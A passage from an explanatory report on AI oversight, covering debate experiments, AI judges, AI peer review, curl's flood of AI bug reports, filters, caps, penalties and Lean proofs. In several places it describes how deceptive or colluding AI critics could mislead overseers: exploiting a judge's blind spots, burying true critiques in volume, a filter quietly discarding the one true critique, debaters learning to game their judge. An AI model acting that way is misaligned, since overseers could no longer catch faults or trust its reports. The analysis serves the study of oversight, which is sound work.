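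Judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. In the pooled results, judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy to 75% but kept only 27.6% of the judgements. An engineer could act only on the confident verdicts, much as a judge can in Bowman's version of debate, but that would leave most disputes open.

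Combining several people's verdicts helped too. Carro and colleagues reanalysed the answers as if people had voted in groups, weighting each vote by the person's confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. The weighting added little to the improvement, since an unweighted majority vote also gained about 19 points, rising from 43.1% to 62.5%. For comparison, three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time will reach a correct majority about 65% of the time. Discussing the debate in groups didn't help, as accuracy was 63.0% before the discussions and 62.2% after.

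A verdict that is right 65.3% of the time moves even odds to slightly less than 2 to 1. That could help decide which critiques to examine more closely, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to deploy a program that holds every customer's records.

### AI systems as judges of the same debates

Companies can't hire enough people to judge every dispute between AI systems, so they may also want AI judges. Carro and colleagues had several models judge the debates, most of them older or smaller than the debaters.

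| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Every AI judge in the table except the smallest did much better than the human judges, although the study's title might suggest the opposite. These models had probably learned the relevant facts in training, so debate could do little to help them. Gemma's result is the worrying one, because its answers were fairly accurate before the debate and no better than chance afterwards.

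Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to start from either a true or a false general belief about each topic, to see whether debate would correct the false ones. Claude Sonnet 4 judges given a false belief were right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while those given a true belief improved slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges given a false belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions also told the judges to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so some of this may reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions.

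Discussion can also make a panel of AI judges less accurate. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority who had the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time during discussion, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models from several companies, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% but slightly lowered that of the Claude panels. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come from the models alone. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. A company that uses AI judges to sort critiques would probably do better to have them vote separately, or at least to avoid having copies of one model reach agreement through discussion.

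### Checking an AI system that is usually right

In both debate studies, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Real AI systems are right much more often than that, and a judge who knows this may stop looking for mistakes.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) studied this with 106 freelancers and a set of 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation involving Lojban, an artificial language. Participants gave an initial opinion, saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and spent about twenty minutes researching the question online before giving a final opinion. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of AI-written research questions meant to help them check the answer.

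Participants with this help were right 73% of the time and those without it 74% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone who always copied the AI system's answer would have scored 75%, so the participants' research introduced at least as many errors as it removed.

It also made people more confident in the AI system's answers, both right and wrong, though their confidence rose less for the wrong ones. Many participants treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the answer. One found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and considered giving the wrong answer a probability of 100%. Similarly, a judge who checks twenty steps of a thousand-step argument and finds no error has learned almost nothing about whether the whole argument is correct.

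The help was not very good. For the twelve questions that the AI system had answered wrongly, experts thought on average only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that better help from a newer model would fail. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people and an even older model, reading short arguments for both answers before talking to the AI system raised accuracy from 69% to 73%, but the AI system alone was again right 75% of the time.

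Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, in which people who could talk to a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On the factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they didn't, and they did best when they sent none. We would expect the opposite if people had succeeded by questioning the model closely, although harder questions may have led to longer conversations. The pattern also fits a simple strategy in which people answer the questions they know and copy the model's answers to the rest. It didn't appear in the experiment's other task, which involved long stories.

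Suppose the engineer knows 40% of the answers to some two-choice questions and guesses the rest, scoring 70%. An AI system is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. If the engineer copies its answer whenever they don't know, their score is

40% + 60% × 75% = 85%

The team scores higher than either would alone, although the engineer hasn't caught any mistakes on the questions where they needed help. As the questions get harder, the share the engineer knows falls towards zero, and the team's score falls to the AI system's own 75%. An experiment that reports only the team's score can therefore make human oversight look better than it is, and this apparent benefit would disappear as AI systems moved beyond what people know.

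These were all honest mistakes, and a deceptive system could choose errors that are harder to find. The study also suggests a harder standard for debate, that it should beat simply believing an AI system that is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method had met this standard with human judges and a leading model as the adviser. In the supersonic-aircraft study, people's final accuracy was 57.6%, while most AI judges were right at least 84% of the time before reading any debate. Participants would have done better by asking one of those AI judges, provided they could trust it to answer honestly.

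### One planted flaw in a research design

Critics of AI research have to judge whether an experiment can show what it is meant to show. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) tested AI systems on this with 1,858 pairs of experimental designs. One design in each pair described an experiment from a highly rated machine-learning paper. The other was the same design with a flaw added by a language model, such as letting information from the test data leak into training or tuning one method more thoroughly than its rival. The median design had about 1,050 words, and the change affected only 2% of them.

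Each model had to choose the sounder design, once with the original shown first and once with it second. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, were right in both orders for 78% to 79% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. They were right in 86% to 88% of individual presentations. Choosing the flawed design is in effect a false critique of the sound one, so even these two models made false critiques in at least 12% of presentations. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right in about 66% of presentations but in both orders for only 43% of pairs.

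The models often identified the relevant change but misjudged its importance. One model preferred a design that leaked information because it openly disclosed the leak. Another treated the exclusion of certain failures as a warning sign when the designs were presented in one order and as the perfect solution when the order was reversed. Models also favoured flawed designs for being more detailed or following common practice, and sometimes repeated a flawed design's own justification as if it were evidence.

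On a harder set of 896 pairs, two of the models became more accurate when told that one design contained a flaw, and improved much more when told what kind of flaw it was. A good critique helps a judge in much the same way, by showing where to look. But Ebadian and colleagues gave only true hints. The engineer would also want to know how often a false hint would make the judge reject a sound design.

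In practice, a critic seldom has a sound version of the work to compare with the flawed one. When models scored each design separately, the best model, Opus 5, rated the original above the tampered version in only 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse this way than in direct comparisons.

These scores may be too low, because Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that some models found easy, and their check with human experts suggests that about 14% of the remaining pairs don't contain a clear flaw. But they regard the scores as optimistic for real oversight, because real research plans can have several flaws that interact, some disagreements can't be settled until somebody runs both experiments, and the models had no opponent trying to mislead them. The study didn't measure how well people do unaided, because the human experts were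 there to check the pairs and knew that one design in each had been altered.

### Judging proposals when experts disagree

Ebadian's models had a right answer to find, but many research proposals can only be judged against what experienced researchers think. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, then discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores.

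Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't change that. But when researchers were strongly confident after a discussion, colleagues who hadn't taken part in it agreed with them 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues built their test from these confident judgements, keeping only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another expert would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. This estimate is rough because it often compares scores from two different people. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

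The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts on 60% of the pairs. Almost all the others scored close to 50%, including models that are excellent at long practical tasks. Each score had a margin of error of about ten points either way. With so few pairs, it is hard to conclude much about how the models rank.

Part of the problem is that when both proposals in a pair responded to the same question, the models paid too much attention to how well each one answered it. They did this even though their instructions included the experts' scoring guide, which told them not to focus on that. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 matched the experts 69% of the time, which implies that it matched them on only about a quarter of the other 18. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

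A low score doesn't prove that a model judged badly, because the experts may have been wrong. They had about ten minutes to score and discuss each proposal. An online commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

TASTE shows how little agreement there can be among the people who would have to settle a dispute. This makes it relevant to the engineer's problem, even though it contained no critiques and nobody was trying to deceive the judge. If a critic says that a safety project is badly conceived and its author disagrees, an overseer who asks two experts may find that they disagree too.

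### Critics that are better at arguing than the judge is at judging

Judges became more accurate when debaters were made more persuasive in Khan and others' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which Carro and colleagues cite. The debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't. The result fits Michael and colleagues' expectation that skill favours the honest side, though here too the debaters' advantage came largely from being able to quote that text.

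Without such a text, the gap in ability between debaters and judge seems to matter. Carro and colleagues describe another 2024 study, by Kenton and others, in which debate offered little benefit over asking the judge directly, and could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Gemma's collapse fits this pattern, but the human judges don't, since they improved despite presumably being further behind the debaters than any of the AI judges were. Carro's team didn't vary the gap deliberately, so they treat this explanation as tentative.

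Training can also teach debaters what a particular judge tends to get wrong. Wells and others (2026) trained debaters with a weaker AI judge. According to Carro and colleagues, accuracy on mathematical problems improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and others found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) that debate made models less likely than ordinary training on AI feedback did to earn rewards by exploiting faults in the scoring. Both results can be true, since debate may be harder to exploit than a single AI judge but still exploitable.

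The debaters in the 507-person study had no training of this kind, and they also couldn't choose what to lie about. An average over claims that researchers picked can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the engineer would correctly reject nine out of ten possible false critiques of the customer-records program but accept the tenth. A critic that picks one at random succeeds 10% of the time, but a critic that knows the engineer well enough to always choose the tenth succeeds every time, even though the engineer's judgment is the same. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed statements measure only the average case. To measure the worst case, researchers would have to let the debaters choose their own falsehoods and reward them for the ones that people believe.

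## What happens when critiques arrive in bulk?

Experiments on judges mostly measure how often a person decides a single dispute correctly. An engineer who reviews AI critiques every day also needs to know what fraction of the ones they accept are true, which depends on how many false ones arrive.

Suppose the critics of the customer-records program submit 1,000 critiques, of which 20 are true. Suppose also that the engineer correctly judges 90% of both the true and the false critiques, which is better than the judges did in any of the debate experiments. The engineer then accepts 18 of the 20 true critiques, but also 98 of the 980 false ones. Only 18 of the 116 accepted critiques, about 16%, are true.

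If half of the 1,000 critiques had been true, the same engineer would have accepted 450 true ones and 50 false ones, so 90% of the accepted critiques would have been true. When only one critique in fifty is true, the engineer has to be right 98% of the time for even half of the accepted critiques to be true.

Checking 1,000 critiques at half an hour each takes 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks. At that rate, checking one critique of each change that Meta's automated system handles would take more than 1,500 people working full time.

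### Ignoring the critics or being misled by them

An engineer who ignores all 1,000 critiques leaves 20 real faults in the program. One who acts on every accepted critique fixes 18 of them, but also makes 98 changes for problems that don't exist or don't matter, and any of those changes could introduce a new fault.

The engineer could demand stronger evidence. Suppose a stricter standard lets through half of the true critiques and only 1% of the false ones. The engineer then accepts ten true critiques and about ten false ones. Half of the accepted critiques are now true, but the engineer has also rejected ten true critiques, and the faults they describe stay in the program.

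With only 100 hours, the engineer could examine 200 of the 1,000 critiques and would find four true ones on average. If the critics sent 10,000 critiques, still with only 20 true ones, the engineer would find fewer than one on average in the same time. Critics could bury a true critique this way on purpose, by colluding, or by accident, through carelessness.

### AI reviews of scientific papers

Scientific conferences already have this problem. AAAI, a large AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. It recruited over 28,000 people to review them and oversee the reviewing. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of every paper that reached the full review stage. The AI system wrote all 22,977 reviews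 in less than a day, for under a dollar each. It gave no scores and didn't replace any human reviewer.

The organisers received 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and senior committee members. On a five-point scale, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points better than human ones at identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews focused more on minor issues and were somewhat more likely to contain technical errors of their own. Some complained that the length of the reviews created extra work. While 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% didn't, only 13.8% of the reviewers and committee members said that an AI review had changed their view of a paper. These are the impressions of people who chose to respond, so they are weak evidence of how many of the criticisms were true.

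For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They considered 82% to 86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms correct, depending on the model, compared with 92% for each paper's best human reviewer and 79% for its worst. Among correct criticisms, the AI reviewers' were more often important than the best human reviewer's. A second scientist independently judged 908 of the criticisms and agreed with the first about correctness 86% of the time. The scientists therefore disagreed with each other about as often as they judged an AI reviewer's criticism incorrect.

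At these rates, a large number of critiques would mislead the engineer much less. If 84% of the critiques were true, about 98% of those the engineer accepted would be true. But Kim and colleagues allowed each AI reviewer at most five criticisms per paper, and a long scientific paper usually contains plenty to object to. A critic searching for a few dangerous faults in a mostly sound program is more likely to produce something like the original 20 true critiques in 1,000.

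The checking also took the scientists 469 hours, or just under ten minutes per criticism. At that rate, checking four criticisms in each of AAAI's AI reviews would take about 14,500 hours, or roughly seven years of full-time work for one person.

Using AI systems to check critiques gives lower error rates, but it's hard to know how far to trust those rates. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on 30 recent papers and found false-positive rates below 10% for most of them. Other AI models decided which criticisms were false, using computer code and algebra software. The researchers compared these models' judgments with a person's on only one paper. For mathematical criticisms, they relied on a component of one of the reviewers they were testing. The low rates may reflect better models or different papers, but AI judges that share the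 reviewers' mistakes would also produce low rates.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) measures only how many planted errors AI reviewers catch. It explains that measuring false alarms would require experts to verify every issue the reviewers raise. Even its 100 planted errors were not all checked by hand.

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, concludes that "trustworthy evaluation is the binding constraint". AI can quickly produce more papers and more reviews, but checking whether the evidence in them is sound still takes a lot of work. The survey adds that tests can overstate an AI reviewer's reliability, because authors who can observe its habits will adapt to them. It also found that safeguards often move work and risk to somebody else. It reports strong evidence that volume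 is growing, but less evidence about how people respond once new rules are in place.

### Bug reports sent to curl

Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that has an estimated thirty billion installations. Anyone can report a suspected security vulnerability to the project, and a small team decides whether it is real. Stenberg has described how AI-written reports first became a nuisance and then became much better.

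| Period | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| Spring 2026 | More than one a day by May | 15% to 16% |
| One Anthropic scan, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% |

In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about a fifth of that year's vulnerability reports to curl were "AI slop", his term for worthless AI-generated reports. Each report took three or four of the team's seven members between half an hour and three hours each, and some members had only about three hours a week for curl. If only one report in twenty is genuine, and three people spend half an hour on each report, the team spends 30 person-hours for every real vulnerability.

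The project stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities early in 2026. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to its level before the flood of AI reports, and more of the other reports identified ordinary bugs. Asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Ending the rewards may also have discouraged people who reported mainly for the money. But reports increased afterwards, and nearly all of them now involved AI, so better tools probably account for much of the improvement.

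The team's workload grew even though the reports got better. On the same assumptions about time, the team now spent about 10 hours per real vulnerability, a third of the 2025 figure. But it received at least three times as many reports, so its total checking time at least tripled. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg writes that he was spending almost all his time on security reports and might soon have to work less for his health. Confirmed vulnerabilities create further work, because somebody has to write a fix, find out when the fault first appeared and publish a warning.

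In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the team confirmed five of them (11%). Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs at all. Following the advice in the remaining report would have introduced the vulnerability it described. By then the team had raised its standard for counting a minor problem as a vulnerability, so the 11% isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figures.

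Only 11% of these reports described a real vulnerability, but 91% described something that needed fixing. Most of the false critiques therefore exaggerated a real fault. A demonstration can show that the fault exists, but someone who knows how people use the program still has to decide how much it matters. Stenberg writes that completely invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring. He adds that AI systems are still poor at telling a bug from a vulnerability, but that people often are too.

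There is no known collusion in either case. A single AI system wrote all of AAAI's AI reviews, and the people who sent reports to curl seem to have wanted money, recognition, or to help. The volume alone strained experts, even though nobody was trying to exhaust them and they could often run a demonstration to see whether a fault was real.

### Second opinions and AI filters

The engineer could ask for a second opinion on each accepted critique. Suppose another engineer, who is also right 90% of the time, examines the 116 accepted critiques, and a third engineer then examines the ones the second accepts.

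| | True critiques accepted | False critiques accepted | Share true | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 18 | 98 | 16% | 500 |
| Two engineers | 16.2 | 9.8 | 62% | 558 |
| Three engineers | 14.6 | 1.0 | 94% | 571 |

The extra opinions take little time because most of the work is in the first examination. But they also lead the engineers to discard some true critiques, and the figures depend on the engineers making independent mistakes. If the first engineer accepts a false critique because it is well written, the second probably will too.

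Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, propose something similar for scientific reviewing. A reviewer who criticises a paper would not also decide how much the criticism counts. Somebody else would first check that the criticism is clear and that evidence supports it. Authors could challenge it, and the record would show which influential criticisms later proved unfounded. This could prevent one reviewer's confident mistake from getting a paper rejected, but it needs more expert time, which is already scarce. Since late October 2026, curl has handled all but the most serious reports in public so that anyone can comment and help judge them.

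An AI filter would save much more time. Suppose a filter correctly classifies 95% of true critiques and 95% of false ones. It passes on 19 true critiques and 49 false ones, and the engineer can examine those 68 in 34 hours instead of spending 500 hours on the full set. If the filter and the engineer make independent mistakes, the engineer then accepts about 17 true critiques and five false ones, so 78% of the accepted critiques are true, which is a large improvement.

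But one of the 932 critiques the filter discarded was true, and the engineer doesn't know which. Checking 100 of them at random would take another 50 hours and have only about an 11% chance of finding it. Overseers could learn more by submitting critiques they already know to be true and seeing how many get through. A filter that passes these might still reject an unusual critique that matters more. If the filter is a copy of the system that wrote the program, it may reject that critique because it has the same blind spot. A filter colluding with the writer would only have to discard that one critique to hide the flaw.

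AAAI's system shows how an automated process can lose true critiques without any bad intent. It examined each paper in five stages, combined the findings, and then criticised and revised its own review. In the researchers' tests, the stage that assessed significance caught 53% of the planted significance errors, but the finished reviews included only 45% of the planted errors. On the other four kinds of error, the finished reviews did at least as well as the specialised stages. An overseer who saw only the finished review would not know that the system had found some errors and left them out.

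Overseers could use another AI system to check the filter, but would then have to decide how far to trust the second system. METR's investigators had the same difficulty with the thousand pages their AI analysts wrote. More checks may still be worthwhile if the systems fail in different ways and people regularly test the whole arrangement with known faults.

### Caps and penalties

A cap limits how many critiques each critic may submit. Suppose ten critics each produce 100 critiques, two of them true, and the company lets each submit only ten. The engineer's work falls from 500 hours to 50. All 20 true critiques may get through if the critics can tell which of their critiques are best, but only about two will if they choose at random.

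Critics therefore need to be good at ranking their own findings, and AAAI's survey respondents thought AI reviews were bad at this. A cap of ten critiques also stops an honest critic from reporting all twelve real faults it has found, but doesn't hinder a colluding critic that wants to submit ten trivial complaints. Overseers could let a critic submit more if its earlier critiques held up, though a critic could build a good record on minor faults before misleading overseers about a major one.

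The curl project tried the strictest possible cap in July 2026, when it refused all vulnerability reports for a month, though paying customers kept their support. Stenberg (2026) calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and went back to improving the program, and he knew of no emergency during the break, but he admits that nobody yet knew whether attackers had benefited. In mid-September, after reporting had resumed, the team received a report of one of the most serious curl vulnerabilities in years. That report would have waited a month if it had arrived in early July.

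Penalties discourage false critiques without limiting the number of true ones. If a critic gains 1 point when the engineer accepts its critique and loses 4 when the engineer rejects it, it breaks even at an 80% chance of acceptance, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4, and should file only when the chance is higher. When the engineer is right 90% of the time, the critic expects to gain 0.5 points from a critique it knows to be true and to lose 3.5 from one it knows to be false, so it does best to file only true critiques.

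The critic is often uncertain. If it assigns a critique a probability x of being true, the critique's chance of acceptance is 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), which exceeds 80% only when x is above 87.5%. The critic would therefore not report a fault it rates as 80% likely. That would be sensible for a misspelled label, but the engineer would want to hear about a leak of every customer's records even if it were only 10% likely. The company could reduce the penalty for serious allegations, but that would give critics an incentive to exaggerate, as many of the reports curl receives already do.

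The penalty also depends on what the engineer believes. If a critic finds a way of presenting a false critique that the engineer accepts 85% of the time, it gains an average of 0.25 by filing it. Training with this penalty would teach the critic to be more persuasive as well as more accurate. The penalty also doesn't deter a critic that cares enough about something else. If delaying a rival's program is worth 5 to the critic, it will accept an average loss of 3.5 to file a critique it knows to be false. A critic that helps the writer by staying silent is never penalized.

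Stenberg found it hard to penalize people effectively. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that he asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans didn't work well because people could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped, though not enough. He also considered charging a fee that would be refunded for a proper report, but thought this would be hostile for a project that tries to be open to everyone. A company that runs its own AI critics has more control, since they can't open new accounts. It can also penalize them in training for false critiques, but only for the ones it detects.

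### Machine-checked proof

Even with filters, caps and penalties, somebody must still decide whether a critique is true. For some mathematical claims, a computer program can do this. People or AI systems can write a mathematical statement and its proof in the programming language Lean, whose checker accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, basic assumptions and earlier results.

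A simple example is the claim that the sum of two even numbers is always even. An even number is twice a whole number, so the two numbers can be written as 2k and 2m. Their sum is 2(k + m), which is also twice a whole number. Lean can check each of these steps. If the author instead wrote that the claim was obvious or that most experts agreed with it, Lean would reject the proof, no matter how persuasive the writing was or how many AI systems supported the claim.

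Suppose an AI system claims that an attacker could break a certain encryption method, and the proof checker Lean accepts its proof. Such an attack is a kind of critique, and experts might ordinarily spend months looking for a mistake in the argument. Here, Lean would already have established that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions.

People would still have to decide what the proof meant for the encryption that governments and companies use. Lean couldn't determine this, because it depends on how the mathematical problem in the proof relates to the systems in use and on what researchers may discover next. People would also have to check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim, since an author can prove a slightly different one.

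Parts of the case for the customer-records program could take this form. The engineer could define a valid login and have an AI system prove that the program never returns a record without one. The engineer would then need to read only the definitions, the assumptions and the statement, perhaps a page in all, rather than the hundred thousand lines of code. But the proof would rest on assumptions about the operating system and the computer, and it wouldn't rule out an employee giving away a password.

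Claims about an AI system's own conduct are much harder to formalise. One example is the claim that the critic will report every serious fault it finds, even when it thinks nobody is watching. A mathematician could in principle describe the critic precisely, because its parameters are exact numbers. But nobody has a precise definition of a serious fault that covers every program, or of what it means for the critic to think it is unobserved. Lean can't check a proof of the claim without these definitions and a mathematical description of the situations the critic might meet, including what people and other AI systems might do.

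Scientific reviewing also has few claims that anyone can settle. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* lists ten criteria that reviewers commonly use. Only one, whether a submission reports everything it should, has a fairly reliable answer at the time of the decision. Four others, including novelty and importance, have no reliable answer yet. Prover-estimator debate doesn't require formal claims, but it protects only sturdy arguments.

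Suppose machine-checked proofs could settle 300 of the original 1,000 critiques, including six of the 20 true ones. The engineer would save 150 hours and could be confident about those six. That would leave 700 critiques, 14 of them true, and 350 hours of work. If the engineer were still right 90% of the time, about 16% of the critiques they accepted from this group would be true, the same share as before.
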